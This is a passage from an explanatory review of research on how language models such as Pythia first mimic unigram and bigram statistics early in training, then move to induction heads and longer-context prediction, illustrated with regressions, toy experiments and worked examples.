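Similarity here means how close the word is in meaning to its context. It was computed with fastText, a tool that represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to words that occur in similar surroundings. The test word's list was compared with the average of the lists for the words before it. After "the chef stirred the", for example, *soup* should score higher than *treaty*. The researchers put all the variables on a common scale so that they could compare the sizes of the coefficients b₁, b₅ and bₛ, and fitted the formula separately at each checkpoint.

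The coefficients went through three phases in all the models:

| Phase | Unigram probability | 5-gram probability | Similarity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises sharply to a peak | dips slightly below zero | rises |
| 2 | falls | rises sharply | may dip briefly |
| 3 | levels off | levels off | levels off |

At the unigram peak, the formula explained between 86 and 98% of the variation in the network's log probabilities, depending on the model. A network at that stage behaves almost like a table of word frequencies with some preference for words related to the context. The fit then dropped sharply. It levelled off in models with fewer than about half a billion weights and fell furthest in the largest ones. The formula explained less than half of the variation only at the very start of training, up to step 128 in the smallest model and up to step 32 in most others. The fit was almost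 the same on test words that the researchers left out of the regression.

Similarity to the context begins to matter in the first phase, before 5-gram probability does. This resembles Choshen and colleagues' finding that young networks behave like bag-of-words models before they behave like n-gram models. A network may loosely pick up the topic of a sentence while it is still learning word frequencies. The regression doesn't prove this, because it omits bigram probability, and similarity could partly reflect its effect. But if networks do pick up topic this early, "n-grams first" leaves out part of the earliest stage.

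The unigram coefficient falls in the second phase but never reaches zero. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that even late in training, the models give frequent words more probability than the 5-gram model would. In a conference poster on the same work, they add that models trained on much more text still over-predict common sequences and words related to the context.

The positive unigram coefficient alone is weaker evidence of over-prediction than it looks, because a network with perfectly accurate predictions could have a positive coefficient too. Many 5-gram probabilities are noisy because they are estimated from only a handful of occurrences, and the best correction for a noisy estimate is to move it partway towards the word's general frequency.

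*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) provides separate evidence that finished models retain word frequencies. It reports that a single direction in a network's internal space encodes them in the released versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia. In Pythia, this direction forms within the first few thousand steps. So the networks retain what they learn in the first phase, whether or not they give it too much weight.

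Michaelov and colleagues also ran the checkpoints on five standard tests, covering grammar, school science, plausible continuations and the last word of a passage. Scores rose mostly after the 5-gram stage. The larger models began to outscore the smaller ones in the third phase, when the formula fit them worst, so their advantage on these tests probably comes from something other than frequency, 5-grams or similarity of topic. Any ability that takes a lot of training will appear late, so this order doesn't show that a network has to learn 5-grams before it can do well. The poster leaves that question open.

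### How much agreement is unavoidable?

A network that predicts English well must agree with n-gram models to some extent, however it works. Imagine a perfect predictor that takes the whole passage into account. If we average its probability for *soup* over all the passages that end in *the*, weighting each by how often it occurs, we get the bigram probability of *soup* after *the*:

P(token | last word) = Σ P(passage | last word) × P(token | passage)

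The sum is over all passages that end in that word, so a perfect predictor would match the bigram table on average even if it had never counted bigrams.

Real networks come close to this when they have little context. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2, Llama and Mamba models on simple children's stories, using contexts of up to about 32 tokens. For a given context length, the models all converged on the same loss, which Das and colleagues take as a strong sign that it is close to the lowest loss achievable with that much context. Only the true probabilities give the lowest possible loss, so networks of any design that come near it will make similar predictions to one another and to an ideal n-gram model.

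Michaelov and colleagues' results give a similar reason for caution. When they replaced the n-gram counts from a model's training text with counts from the other collection, the regressions hardly changed. A high correlation therefore shows that a network's predictions follow the statistics of English, but not that the network learned them from its particular training text.

The later fall in correlation is more informative than the rise. A bigram model gives *soup* the same probability after a passage ending in "the guest ate the" as after one ending in "the judge read the", because it uses only the last word. A perfect predictor gives *soup* a much higher probability after the first. The network's correlation with the bigram model rises above the perfect predictor's and then falls back, which improvement alone would not produce. At the peak, the network's predictions must therefore be too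 similar across passages that end in the same word.

Even an overshoot doesn't reveal whether the network has stored word pairs or broader categories, since either could produce it.

Data on human reading point to a change at about the same time. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) used eye-tracking records from 470 people reading 55 short passages. People look longer at words that are harder to predict, and their reading times correlate best with unigram and bigram surprisal. Pythia's surprisals generally fitted the reading times best when they were most like n-gram surprisals, and the fit worsened as training continued. The reading times don't depend on the researchers' n-gram tables, so the peaks are less likely to be an artefact of how those tables were built.

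### A rule for each prediction

The regression uses the same formula for every word at a given checkpoint, but Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, looked for a separate n-gram rule for each prediction.

Each of the 378 rules keeps some of the last seven tokens, drops others and replaces others with a wildcard. Given "the tired dog", one rule looks up what follows those exact words in the training text. Another drops *tired* and looks up "the dog", and a third allows any word between *the* and *dog*. Every rule gets its probabilities by counting, as in an ordinary n-gram model. For each prediction, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the network's and checked whether both gave the highest probability to the same token. The main tests used a transformer with 160 million weights trained on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's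 stories, and one with 1.4 billion weights trained on Wikipedia.

| Rule used | Same top choice, TinyStories | Same top choice, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Always the longest match in the training text | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Closest ordinary n-gram | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Closest rule that may also drop tokens | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Closest of all 378 rules | 78.9% | 67.7% |

It is easy to read too much into the 79% and 68% in the bottom row, because choosing the rule requires already knowing the network's answer. Nguyen calls the rules descriptive, not explanatory, because the method doesn't predict which rule will fit. The top row is a fairer measure of how well an n-gram model could stand in for the network, and on Wikipedia the n-gram model matches fewer than half of the network's top choices.

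Two predictions can also share a top choice but assign very different probabilities. Nguyen measured this difference with the variational distance, the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one prediction into the other. The distance between the model's prediction and the closest of the 378 rules averaged 27% on TinyStories and 39% on Wikipedia.

Some of the remaining 21 to 32% of predictions, where even the closest rule has a different top choice from the model, are probably noise. Nguyen trained five copies of the TinyStories model on the same stories in different orders. When the copies agreed on a prediction, some n-gram rule usually described it well, even if the context was rare in the training text. No single rule could fit all five copies when they disagreed, and Nguyen suggests treating those predictions as noise.

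Other mismatches may reflect abilities that the rules leave out. The rules use at most the previous seven tokens, so they would miss a character's name from the start of a story. They take their counts only from the training text, so they miss patterns that the network picks up from the current passage. They also work with individual tokens, and Nguyen speculates that a network might apply similar rules to categories of words. The study doesn't measure how much each of these abilities contributes to the mismatches.

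Nguyen also followed the TinyStories model through training. The distance between its predictions and the closest rule with up to four tokens of context first fell and later rose. Fehlauer and colleagues' objection to correlations doesn't apply to this rise, because Nguyen's measure compares the probabilities directly. With six or seven tokens of context, the distance was still falling at the end of training, so the growing agreement with these longer rules could simply come from the network getting better.

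The network's size made little difference to these results. After one pass through the training text, the top choices matched about 78% of the time on TinyStories for both the 160-million and the 1.4-billion-weight model, and 64% and 65% of the time, respectively, on Wikipedia. This seems to conflict with the larger drop in fit that Michaelov and colleagues found in large models. The results probably differ because Nguyen could choose a new rule for each token, while Michaelov and colleagues used one weighting for all the words. A large model's individual predictions may still resemble n-gram predictions even though no single weighting fits them all.

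### Do networks have to start this way?

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models perhaps "cannot help but first crawl through n-gram predictions". They think the task of predicting the next word may matter more than the network's design.

The order may be the same because short n-grams capture the quickest early gains, whatever the network's design. Learning that *the* is common lowers the loss in almost every passage, while learning what follows *ate the* helps only where those words occur.

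The evidence shows that the order is widespread, but not that it is inevitable. All the networks started from random weights and learned to predict mostly English text, and the Mamba and RWKV models were small. Newer models are difficult to check because their developers don't always release early enough checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) found that Pythia begins to learn word forms within its first 100 million tokens, but could not look for the same turning point in the newer OLMo 3, which has no public checkpoints from that period.

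A stronger test would be to change the starting point. Several groups have done this with pre-pretraining, which means training a network on artificial sequences before training it on ordinary text. One popular choice is Shuffle-Dyck, whose sequences contain many types of bracket that must each be closed eventually. Because the vocabulary changes, researchers often reset the parts of the network tied to particular tokens before training on text.

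Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, used this method with a transformer of 127 million weights. After training on 10 million words of English, the model had up to 11% lower perplexity if it had trained earlier on Shuffle-Dyck. Earlier training on German or Turkish lowered perplexity by 35 to 37%, even after the reset. Most of the benefit from natural language came from attention heads that work together to copy patterns. When a word reappears in a passage, an induction head finds its earlier occurrence and predicts the word that followed it.

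The researchers then built this mechanism by hand in an otherwise random network. After 30 million words of English, its perplexity was 70.5, compared with 88.4 for an ordinary network and 70.9 for one that had first trained on other English text. In Fittschen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary networks form the mechanism themselves after roughly 15 to 30 million words, and most of the advantage then disappears. So a different starting point can change early training, at least by letting the network copy from the context sooner.

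In other studies the benefits lasted longer. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a network with 254 million weights on formal logical derivations and then on about 100 billion tokens of text. Within the first billion tokens, its perplexity was clearly better than that of a network trained only on text, but the final difference was only 1%. On 17 simple tasks, such as forming word endings and answering questions about a passage, it averaged 87.4% and the text-only network averaged 77.3%. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found gains averaging about one percentage point in models with up to 3 billion weights, and a smaller gain at 7 billion. They attribute these gains to better retrieval of earlier material, because grammar scores did not consistently improve.

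These gains are not always reliable. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) tested the method in six European languages and found that the same setup could help with one random seed and hurt with another.

None of these four studies measured the n-gram phase, and two checked their models too rarely to see much of it. Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 390 million tokens, but the GPT-2 runs of Chang and colleagues reached their unigram peak after about 33 million. Yamaguchi and colleagues first evaluated their models after 2.1 billion tokens, roughly when Pythia reaches its bigram and trigram peaks. Fittschen and colleagues followed the first few million words, but they tracked perplexity and induction heads and didn't compare their models' predictions with those of n-gram models.

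This kind of pre-pretraining probably can't remove the unigram stage, because a network that has lost everything tied to particular tokens still has to learn how common each new token is. Pre-pretraining could more easily change the bigram and trigram stages, because a network that can already copy from its context has another way to predict the next word while it learns which words usually go together.

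## Pythia models tested on text made by n-gram models

Any good network will agree with n-gram models to some extent on ordinary text, so agreement there is weak evidence that the network relies on n-gram statistics. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) largely avoids this problem by measuring how well Pythia checkpoints predict long passages generated by n-gram models. A passage generated by a bigram model follows the word-pair statistics of English but otherwise has no grammar, topic or meaning. A network that has learned only bigrams should predict it about as well as possible, while a network that also relies on grammar and meaning will often be wrong.

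### Grafting and deletion

Belrose and colleagues proposed two criteria for when a network uses only the simplest statistics of its input, up to some order k. In text, first-order statistics are how often each token occurs, second-order statistics are how often two tokens occur together, and so on. First, grafting the low-order statistics of one class onto examples of another should make the network respond as if the examples had changed class. Second, deleting the higher-order statistics while keeping the low-order ones should not make the network do worse. They applied both criteria to image classifiers, but only the second to language models.

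Deletion here means making the text as random as possible while keeping the chosen frequencies. To keep only bigrams, a program draws each token at random from those that follow the previous token in the training text, in proportion to how often each one follows it. The toy corpus of cooks and guests could produce the ungrammatical sentence "the cook ate the guest ate the soup", in which every neighbouring pair of words occurs in the corpus.

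The researchers counted unigrams and bigrams across Pythia's whole training text and used the counts to generate passages of 2,049 tokens. They then measured the loss of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights on 4,096 passages at each checkpoint. The lowest average loss any predictor can reach on such text is its entropy, which is the average surprisal under the n-gram model that generated it. The entropy was 2.89 bits per byte for the unigram text and 2.04 for the bigram text (a byte is about one letter of English), so knowing the previous token lowers the minimum loss by 0.85 bits per byte.

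A network's loss on these passages also measures how far its predictions are from those of the n-gram model:

loss on n-gram text = entropy of the text + average KL(n-gram model, network)

The entropy stays the same throughout training, so any change in the loss is a change in the KL divergence. Fehlauer and colleagues' objection to correlations therefore doesn't apply. Belrose and colleagues also directly calculated the KL divergence between the n-gram models' predictions and those of each checkpoint, for different model sizes and random seeds.

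### The loss falls, rises and falls again

On both unigram and bigram text, the loss fell steeply at first, reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. The low point came earlier for unigram text than for bigram text. Repeat runs with other random seeds gave almost the same curves. The researchers also trained two small Pythia models with a learning rate that rose over the first 14,300 steps, a tenth of the run. This didn't consistently change the shape of the curves, so the early stages are probably not caused by the learning rate warm-up.

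The rise is the best evidence here for an n-gram phase. The passages contain only unigram or bigram statistics, so a network can only get worse at predicting them if its predictions move away from those statistics. By step 1,024, the networks had presumably begun to use more of the preceding text, which improves their predictions on real text but worsens them on these passages.

Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which the network uses earlier tokens in a passage to predict later ones better. They checked this in the largest model, Pythia-12B, by comparing the loss at different positions in the passages. Early in training, the loss was the same at every position. By step 1,000 it was somewhat lower at later positions in the unigram passages, and after step 8,000 it was lower at later positions in both unigram and bigram passages. The researchers call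 this evidence correlational. The timing also doesn't match perfectly, because the loss on bigram text starts to fall again at about step 1,024, well before Pythia-12B shows any in-context learning on that text.

It is also unclear what the network learns from the passage. Two thousand tokens are far too few to show which of some 50,000 tokens tends to follow which. But every passage has the same statistics as the training text, so the network doesn't need to learn them from the passage. It could detect that the passage is scrambled and go back to frequencies it has already stored. The loss would decline along the passage then too. Consistent with this, the loss in the later checkpoints rose over the first few tokens of a passage before it declined, probably because scrambled text looks like ordinary text until a token doesn't fit.

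Finished models do fall back on stored word frequencies in this way. *The Direction of Ignorance* splits each prediction into two parts:

P(token | context) ∝ P(unigram)^λ × (what the context suggests)

The exponent λ measures how heavily the model relies on word frequency, from 0 (no weight) to 1 (full weight). In Llama models, λ fell quickly over the first tokens of a coherent Wikipedia passage. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, which leaves little except unigram statistics, λ stayed high to the end in the model they tested. When they joined two unrelated articles, λ jumped at the join and then declined again.

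In the smaller Pythia models, the loss on n-gram text rose again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that all the models learn n-gram statistics early, that more sophisticated features later crowd them out, and that larger models have more room to keep both.

On 3-gram and 4-gram text, the loss never rose, although on 3-gram text it stopped falling for a while around when the unigram and bigram curves rose. The correlations that Michaelov and colleagues measured did peak for these longer n-grams, but because the loss didn't rise, the evidence for separate trigram and 4-gram stages is weaker than the evidence for unigram and bigram stages.

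The test may also have been less fair for the longer n-grams, because the researchers counted them in only part of the training text. A 4-gram model with few counts often has only one possible continuation, so it copies real sentences, as the 4-gram model of Shakespeare's plays copied *King John*. A network that is getting better at English will keep improving on copied sentences, which could hide a rise in its loss.

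### A fraction of one per cent of training

Each Pythia training step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, according to *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models. The full run has 143,000 steps.

| Event | Step | Tokens read | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest low point in the loss on n-gram text | 64 | 0.13 billion | 0.04% |
| Latest low point | 256 | 0.54 billion | 0.2% |
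| Loss starts to fall again | about 1,024 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| In-context learning on bigram text (Pythia-12B) | after 8,000 | over 17 billion | over 5.6% |
| End of training | 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% |

These steps are approximate because the developers saved checkpoints only at powers of two up to step 512 and then every 1,000 steps. The point at "1,024" is the checkpoint at step 1,000.

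The networks therefore first come close to unigram and bigram models within the first 0.2% of training. Belrose and colleagues report that the loss later falls even lower, meaning a closer match, but they attribute this to in-context learning. The 0.2% figure depends on the length of the run as well as on the n-gram phase. If Pythia's training run had been ten times as long, step 256 would have come after 0.02% of it. The number of tokens doesn't apply to other models either, because Pythia's batches are unusually large for small models, so each update of the weights uses more text. The GPT-2 models of Chang and colleagues reached their unigram peak after 33 million tokens, which Pythia would process in only 16 steps.

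The timing also depends on the measure. Michaelov and colleagues found the highest correlation with bigrams at around step 1,000, when the loss on bigram text had already risen most of the way. They tested on real English, where a network that has started to use longer context still makes predictions similar to the bigram model's for many words. On bigram text, using longer context makes the predictions worse, so bigram text probably reveals the change sooner.

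Longer n-grams take longer to fit. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used trivia questions to compare Pythia checkpoints with a model that always uses the longest match in the training text. In this test, 89% of the matches were five tokens or shorter. Agreement between the two kept rising well after the learning-rate warm-up, while Pythia's internal representations spread out over more dimensions. Agreement peaked towards the end of that expansion, then levelled off or declined slightly. So the 0.2% figure is fair for unigrams and bigrams but too low for an n-gram phase that includes 4-grams and 5-grams.

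### Simple statistics first

Belrose and colleagues treat the n-gram phase as one case of a wider tendency called the distributional simplicity bias. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the idea to a 2023 study by Refinetti and colleagues. Networks in that study first learned differences between averages, then how pairs of measurements vary together, and later more complicated relationships. Statisticians describe these patterns with moments. The first moment is an average, the second is the average of a product of two numbers, the third of a product of three, and so on.

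Text consists of words, so it needs a translation into numbers before it has moments. One-hot encoding gives every word in the vocabulary its own slot at every position and puts a 1 in the slot of the word that occurs there and a 0 in all the others. Take a vocabulary of two words, *rice* and *soup*, and four texts of two words each:

| Text | 1st is *rice* | 1st is *soup* | 2nd is *rice* | 2nd is *soup* | "1st is *rice*" × "2nd is *soup*" |
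|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rice soup | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| rice soup | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| rice rice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| soup rice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average of a single column is a first moment, which is the frequency of a word at that position. The product in the last column is 1 only if both words are present, so its average, a second moment, is the frequency of the pair *rice soup*. Averaging the product of three columns would give the frequency of a three-word combination. Belrose and colleagues prove that every moment of one-hot text is the frequency of some combination of words, and that every such frequency is a moment. They also prove that if two collections of text have the same frequencies up to order k, their moments up to order k still match after the network converts each token into its internal list of numbers. Learning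 averages before correlations in other kinds of data therefore corresponds to learning unigrams before bigrams in text.

The researchers also suggest why simple statistics might come first. For a single input x with average μ, they write the average loss as a series:

average loss = L(μ) + L″(μ)/2 × E[(x−μ)²] + L‴(μ)/6 × E[(x−μ)³] + …

L is the loss as a function of the input, the dashes mark its derivatives, and E means "the average of". Each term contains one moment of the data, divided by 2, 6, 24 and so on. The later terms therefore start out very small unless the derivatives are very large, so a network at first has most to gain from the early ones. The researchers offer this as motivation rather than proof.

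Image classifiers learn in the same order. Belrose and colleagues edited pictures of one class to match the averages and pairwise correlations of another. After 1,024 training steps, one type of network put over 40% of the edited pictures in the new class, compared with 10% by chance. Later in training, the networks became much less sensitive to such edits, and their accuracy on the altered images often fell below chance.

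Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks learn the most frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in nature happen to be simple. Frequency and simplicity are hard to separate in text because any three-word sequence contains two-word sequences that are at least as frequent. The Pythia results are therefore consistent with networks learning either frequent patterns first or simple patterns first.

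### Pairs of words at a distance

The theorem's second-order statistics include pairs of words that are not neighbours, such as *the* and *dog* with any word between them. Belrose and colleagues left these combinations with gaps, called skip-grams, out of the test passages because they would have needed too much memory. Text generated by a bigram model therefore lacks many of the theorem's second-order statistics. When the loss on such text rises, the network may have begun to use three-word combinations, or it may only have begun to use pairs of words further apart.

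Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, come closest to filling this gap. They built networks whose depth limits how many tokens can jointly affect one another, however far apart they are, and used them to rewrite children's stories. With a limit of three tokens, the rewriting produced phrases such as "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". They also made versions with limits of 9 and 33 tokens. They then trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on the original stories and tested it on the rewritten ones. Its loss on the simplest versions levelled off within 500 steps, while its loss on the more complex ones kept falling until the end of training.

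This suggests that the number of words in a pattern matters, not just how close together they are. It may also explain why Choshen and colleagues' young networks resembled bag-of-words models before they resembled n-gram models. A link between the next word and a topic word ten places back involves only two words, so by this measure it is as simple as a bigram. If so, "combinations of few words first" describes the start of training better than "n-grams first". However, the evidence comes from small models, and Rende and colleagues can't rule out that their rewritten stories kept traces of the originals.

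None of these tests changed the networks' training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, notes that controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence, but researchers rarely make them at realistic scale because of the cost.

### What remains inside a trained network

The rise in loss on bigram text could mean that a network has lost its knowledge of bigrams or that it has kept that knowledge and added to it. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for bigram predictions inside GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about a billion weights. They froze each network and trained a mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. The training favoured masks that kept few weights and made the network predict like a bigram model.

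About 10 million weights were enough to approximate a bigram model, whatever the size of the network. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the weights gave surprisals that correlated at 0.96 with those of a bigram model, compared with 0.63 for the full network. These counts exclude the weights tied to particular tokens at the input and output, which the mask always kept. The largest share of the selected weights was in the first layer, in the part that processes each token separately.

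Training a mask is a form of learning, so it might create bigram predictions that the network never makes. Chang and Bergen found bigram subnetworks even in untrained networks, though these matched the bigram model less well. Removing the subnetwork provides better evidence. Doing so badly damaged the trained models, which then repeated a single frequent token, while removing a random set of weights of the same size and layout had almost no effect. Removing a slightly larger set of weights, which the researchers had selected for its importance to the whole model, did about as much damage. The bigram weights therefore matter to a finished model, although its outputs no longer look much like bigram predictions.

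In Pythia-1B, the subnetwork matched the bigram model best at around step 4,000, more than two thousand steps after the full network's own correlation with bigrams had peaked. The network therefore kept learning bigrams after its overall behaviour had moved away from them. Later in training, it needed more weights to make the same bigram predictions. A subnetwork of half a million weights reached a correlation of 0.95 at step 4,000 but only 0.92 at the end of training, and Chang and Bergen suggest that the network partly reuses these weights for subtler predictions. This supports the "refinement" part of the original claim. The results also count against the idea that small models literally forget their n-grams, since even the fully trained Pythia-70M contains a subnetwork that correlates with bigrams at 0.96.

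The network's internal representations also change abruptly at about the time the loss on bigram text begins to rise. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, ran 96 long documents through networks and measured, at each layer, how easily one document's representations can be told from those of others and over how many dimensions the tokens within a document vary. In eight fully trained models from five families, both measures settled at similar intermediate values within the first few layers. In untrained networks, they usually kept changing from layer to layer until the tokens within a document had nearly the same representation or the documents were hard to tell apart.

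Song and colleagues then followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. At step 256, almost none of the states in the deeper layers were in the region typical of finished models, and at step 512 the vast majority were. Over the same interval, the change made by one layer stopped depending on the change made by the layer before. The researchers interpret this as a phase transition, a sudden reorganization. However, they followed only one run, and no checkpoint exists between steps 256 and 512, so the reorganization could have taken up to 256 steps. They also didn't compare the model's predictions with n-grams, so only the timing links the reorganization to the end of the bigram stage.

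## Small transformers trained on artificial sequences: how one stage gives way to the next

The Pythia networks begin to move away from bigram prediction by about step 256. They might then be extending a table of stored frequencies to longer and rarer contexts, as "refinement of the tail n-gram probabilities" suggests, or they might have learned a way of predicting that no such table could provide. These two possibilities are hard to distinguish in ordinary text, so several groups have trained small transformers on artificial sequences, whose statistics they can set so that a stored table is of little use.

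### Counting in the corpus and counting in the passage

The n-gram counts discussed so far came from the whole training text, but the same formula also works with counts from the passage the model is reading.

Suppose a story has mentioned Mrs Dursley twice and Mrs Potter once, and the next sentence begins with *Mrs*. An in-context bigram model, which counts word pairs only in the passage, gives *Dursley* a probability of 2/3 and *Potter* 1/3. A corpus bigram model divides its probability among all the words that follow *Mrs* anywhere in the training text, so both names get very little.

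A network can store corpus n-grams in its weights, but in-context n-grams change from one text to the next, as names do between stories, so it needs a procedure for collecting them from each input. Whether the result still counts as n-gram prediction depends partly on the definition. An in-context bigram probability is a relative frequency given one preceding token, like any other bigram probability, but it can't be looked up in a table of corpus counts.

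### An induction head, step by step

The best-understood procedure of this kind is the induction head, the copying mechanism that Fittschen and colleagues built by hand. It needs two attention layers. Take the sequence "Mrs Dursley greeted Mrs", with each word as one token:

| Position | Token | Label from the first layer | Does the label match the current token, *Mrs*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | no |
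| 2 | Dursley | follows *Mrs* | yes |
| 3 | greeted | follows *Dursley* | no |
| 4 | Mrs | follows *greeted* | no |

In the first layer, a head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the earlier token's identity into the later position as a label. In the second layer, another head compares the current token, the final *Mrs*, with these labels. It finds a match at position 2 and copies the token there, which raises the probability of *Dursley*. If several positions match, the head can spread its attention over them, and the copied tokens together give the in-context bigram frequencies.

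One ordinary attention layer isn't enough, because when its head compares the final *Mrs* with *Dursley* at position 2, that position contains no information yet about which word came before it.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) test for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens. Corpus statistics can't help predict random tokens, so a head that predicts the repeat must be using earlier tokens in the sequence. They stress that such heads are "*not* memorizing a fixed table of n-gram statistics", since the rule the heads follow works for any pair of tokens.

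### Stored pairs first, copying later

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) created sequences in which counts from the whole corpus and counts from the current sequence both help prediction. They generated the sequences from the frequencies of characters and character pairs in Shakespeare, but gave a few trigger characters in each sequence a fixed successor, drawn afresh for that sequence. If *t* is a trigger, *s* might follow it throughout one sequence and *k* throughout the next. Corpus bigrams are the best guide to what follows any other character, but a model can learn what follows *t* only from earlier in the same sequence.

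From a trigger's second appearance onwards, a two-layer transformer predicted its successor correctly more than 99% of the time if every sequence used the same triggers, and 95% of the time if the triggers varied. A one-layer transformer was correct about 55% of the time.

The researchers then followed a simplified two-layer model through training. It learned the corpus bigrams quickly and the induction head more slowly. The bigrams were mostly stored in a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, while the attention layers did the copying. The trained model could therefore predict the next token from the corpus bigrams or by copying from earlier in the sequence. When the triggers varied between sequences, either method could apply to the same token, and the model often used the induction head.

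Bietti and colleagues also found an order within the induction head by freezing parts of the model for the first 300 steps. The model had to learn the weights that turn a copied character into a prediction first, and training the attention weights without them achieved nothing. When the model learns these weights, its attention is still spread evenly over the sequence, so it works with an unordered bag of characters. This may be related to the bag-of-words stage that Choshen and colleagues saw early in the training of networks on real text.

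When the researchers drew the successors from Shakespeare's character pairs instead of choosing them uniformly, the model was less accurate on unusual successors. Models seem to learn a weaker copying mechanism when stored frequencies are nearly enough to predict the training text.

Other small experiments support the view that models learn copying separately. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a two-layer model by 19 numbers, three of which make up an induction head. The growth of these three drives the fall in loss. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the induction head emerged slightly sooner. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network had to copy the correct one of two labels from its context. It chose between them at random for a while, then jumped to 99.99% accuracy. Heads in the first layer had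 helped to lower the loss early on, perhaps by using simple combinations of three tokens. By the end, cutting their direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so the new mechanism here had replaced the old one instead of refining it.

### Sequences in which a stored table is useless

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) removed the corpus statistics. Their training sequences were mostly 100 tokens long and used only two or three symbols. They generated each sequence from its own Markov chain, a new random table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. Across all the sequences, every symbol follows every other equally often, so a bigram model of the whole corpus does no better than guessing evenly.

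Suppose that in one sequence, A leads to B 90% of the time and B leads to A 50% of the time. B then makes up about 64% of the sequence. After a long stretch of it, three strategies give these predictions:

| Strategy | Probability of B after A | Probability of B after B |
|---|---|---|
| Guess evenly | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| In-context unigrams | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| In-context bigrams | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Two-layer transformers went through the three strategies in this order. The loss dropped quickly to the level of in-context unigrams, barely improved for a long time, and then dropped quickly to nearly the lowest possible value. During the second drop, the model's predictions moved from the unigram strategy towards the bigram one, as measured by KL divergence. All ten runs with different random seeds followed the same course, although the drops came at slightly different steps. When the next symbol depended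 on the previous two, a model with three heads per layer went through four stages, ending with in-context trigrams.

A network can progress from shorter to longer n-grams even if it has no corpus frequencies to memorize, so this order alone isn't enough to tell whether a network is memorizing a table of n-gram frequencies.

The unigram stage doesn't seem to help models learn the bigram strategy either. Edelman and colleagues also trained models on sequences in which both symbols were equally common, so that predicting from unigrams was no better than guessing. These models learned the bigram strategy much faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. A simplified network could represent the unigram solution but spent little or no time at it, so the length of the unigram stage depends on the network's design as well as on the data.

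### Why training lingers at the simpler solution

Suppose the network from the earlier example reads "ate the" and "read the" equally often, and *soup* comes next 90% of the time after the first and 10% of the time after the second. A bigram model uses only *the* to predict the next word, so its best estimate for *soup* is 0.5 in both cases. That is 0.4 too low after "ate the" and 0.4 too high after "read the". These errors push any weight that responds only to *the* equally in opposite directions, so they cancel.

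To do better, the network must use the verb. In a transformer, this takes at least two components, such as a head that fetches the verb and later weights that act on what the head has fetched. The simplest version has one weight for each:

score for *soup* = a × v × s

P(*soup*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here a is how strongly the head fetches the verb, v is how strongly the output uses it, and s is +1 for *ate* and −1 for *read*. At the bigram solution, the slope of the loss is −0.4 × v with respect to a, and −0.4 × a with respect to v. If both weights are zero, both slopes are zero and the weights don't change. If both are 0.01, each slope is only −0.004 and the weights grow slowly, because the verb can improve the prediction only when the head fetches it and the output uses it.

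With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight at first grows by only 4% per step. The table compares the resulting loss with that of a model in which one weight connects the verb directly to the prediction. The lowest possible loss is 0.47 bits.

| Step | Loss with two weights multiplied together | Loss with one direct weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
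| 150 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The first model seems to learn nothing for 50 steps, although its weights have grown sevenfold by then. It then learns most of the pattern within another hundred steps, without any new information. The same kind of delay could also plausibly explain why corpus bigrams come early in Bietti and colleagues' model. A direct connection from the current token to the next one can store bigrams, whereas an induction head needs several parts that are useful only in combination.

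Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, proved a general result of this kind. For each weight, the slope of the loss is an average of two things multiplied together:

slope = average of Σ [P(model) − P(true)] × [effect of the weight on log P(model)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose the model gives the correct probabilities given only the last token, and the effect of each weight also depends only on that token. Then the errors cancel among passages that end in the same token, so the slope is zero. Varre and colleagues set the weights of a simplified two-layer transformer to compute in-context unigrams, bigrams and so on, by switching off the heads that would fetch earlier tokens. They showed that all of these shorter n-gram solutions nearly meet the condition.

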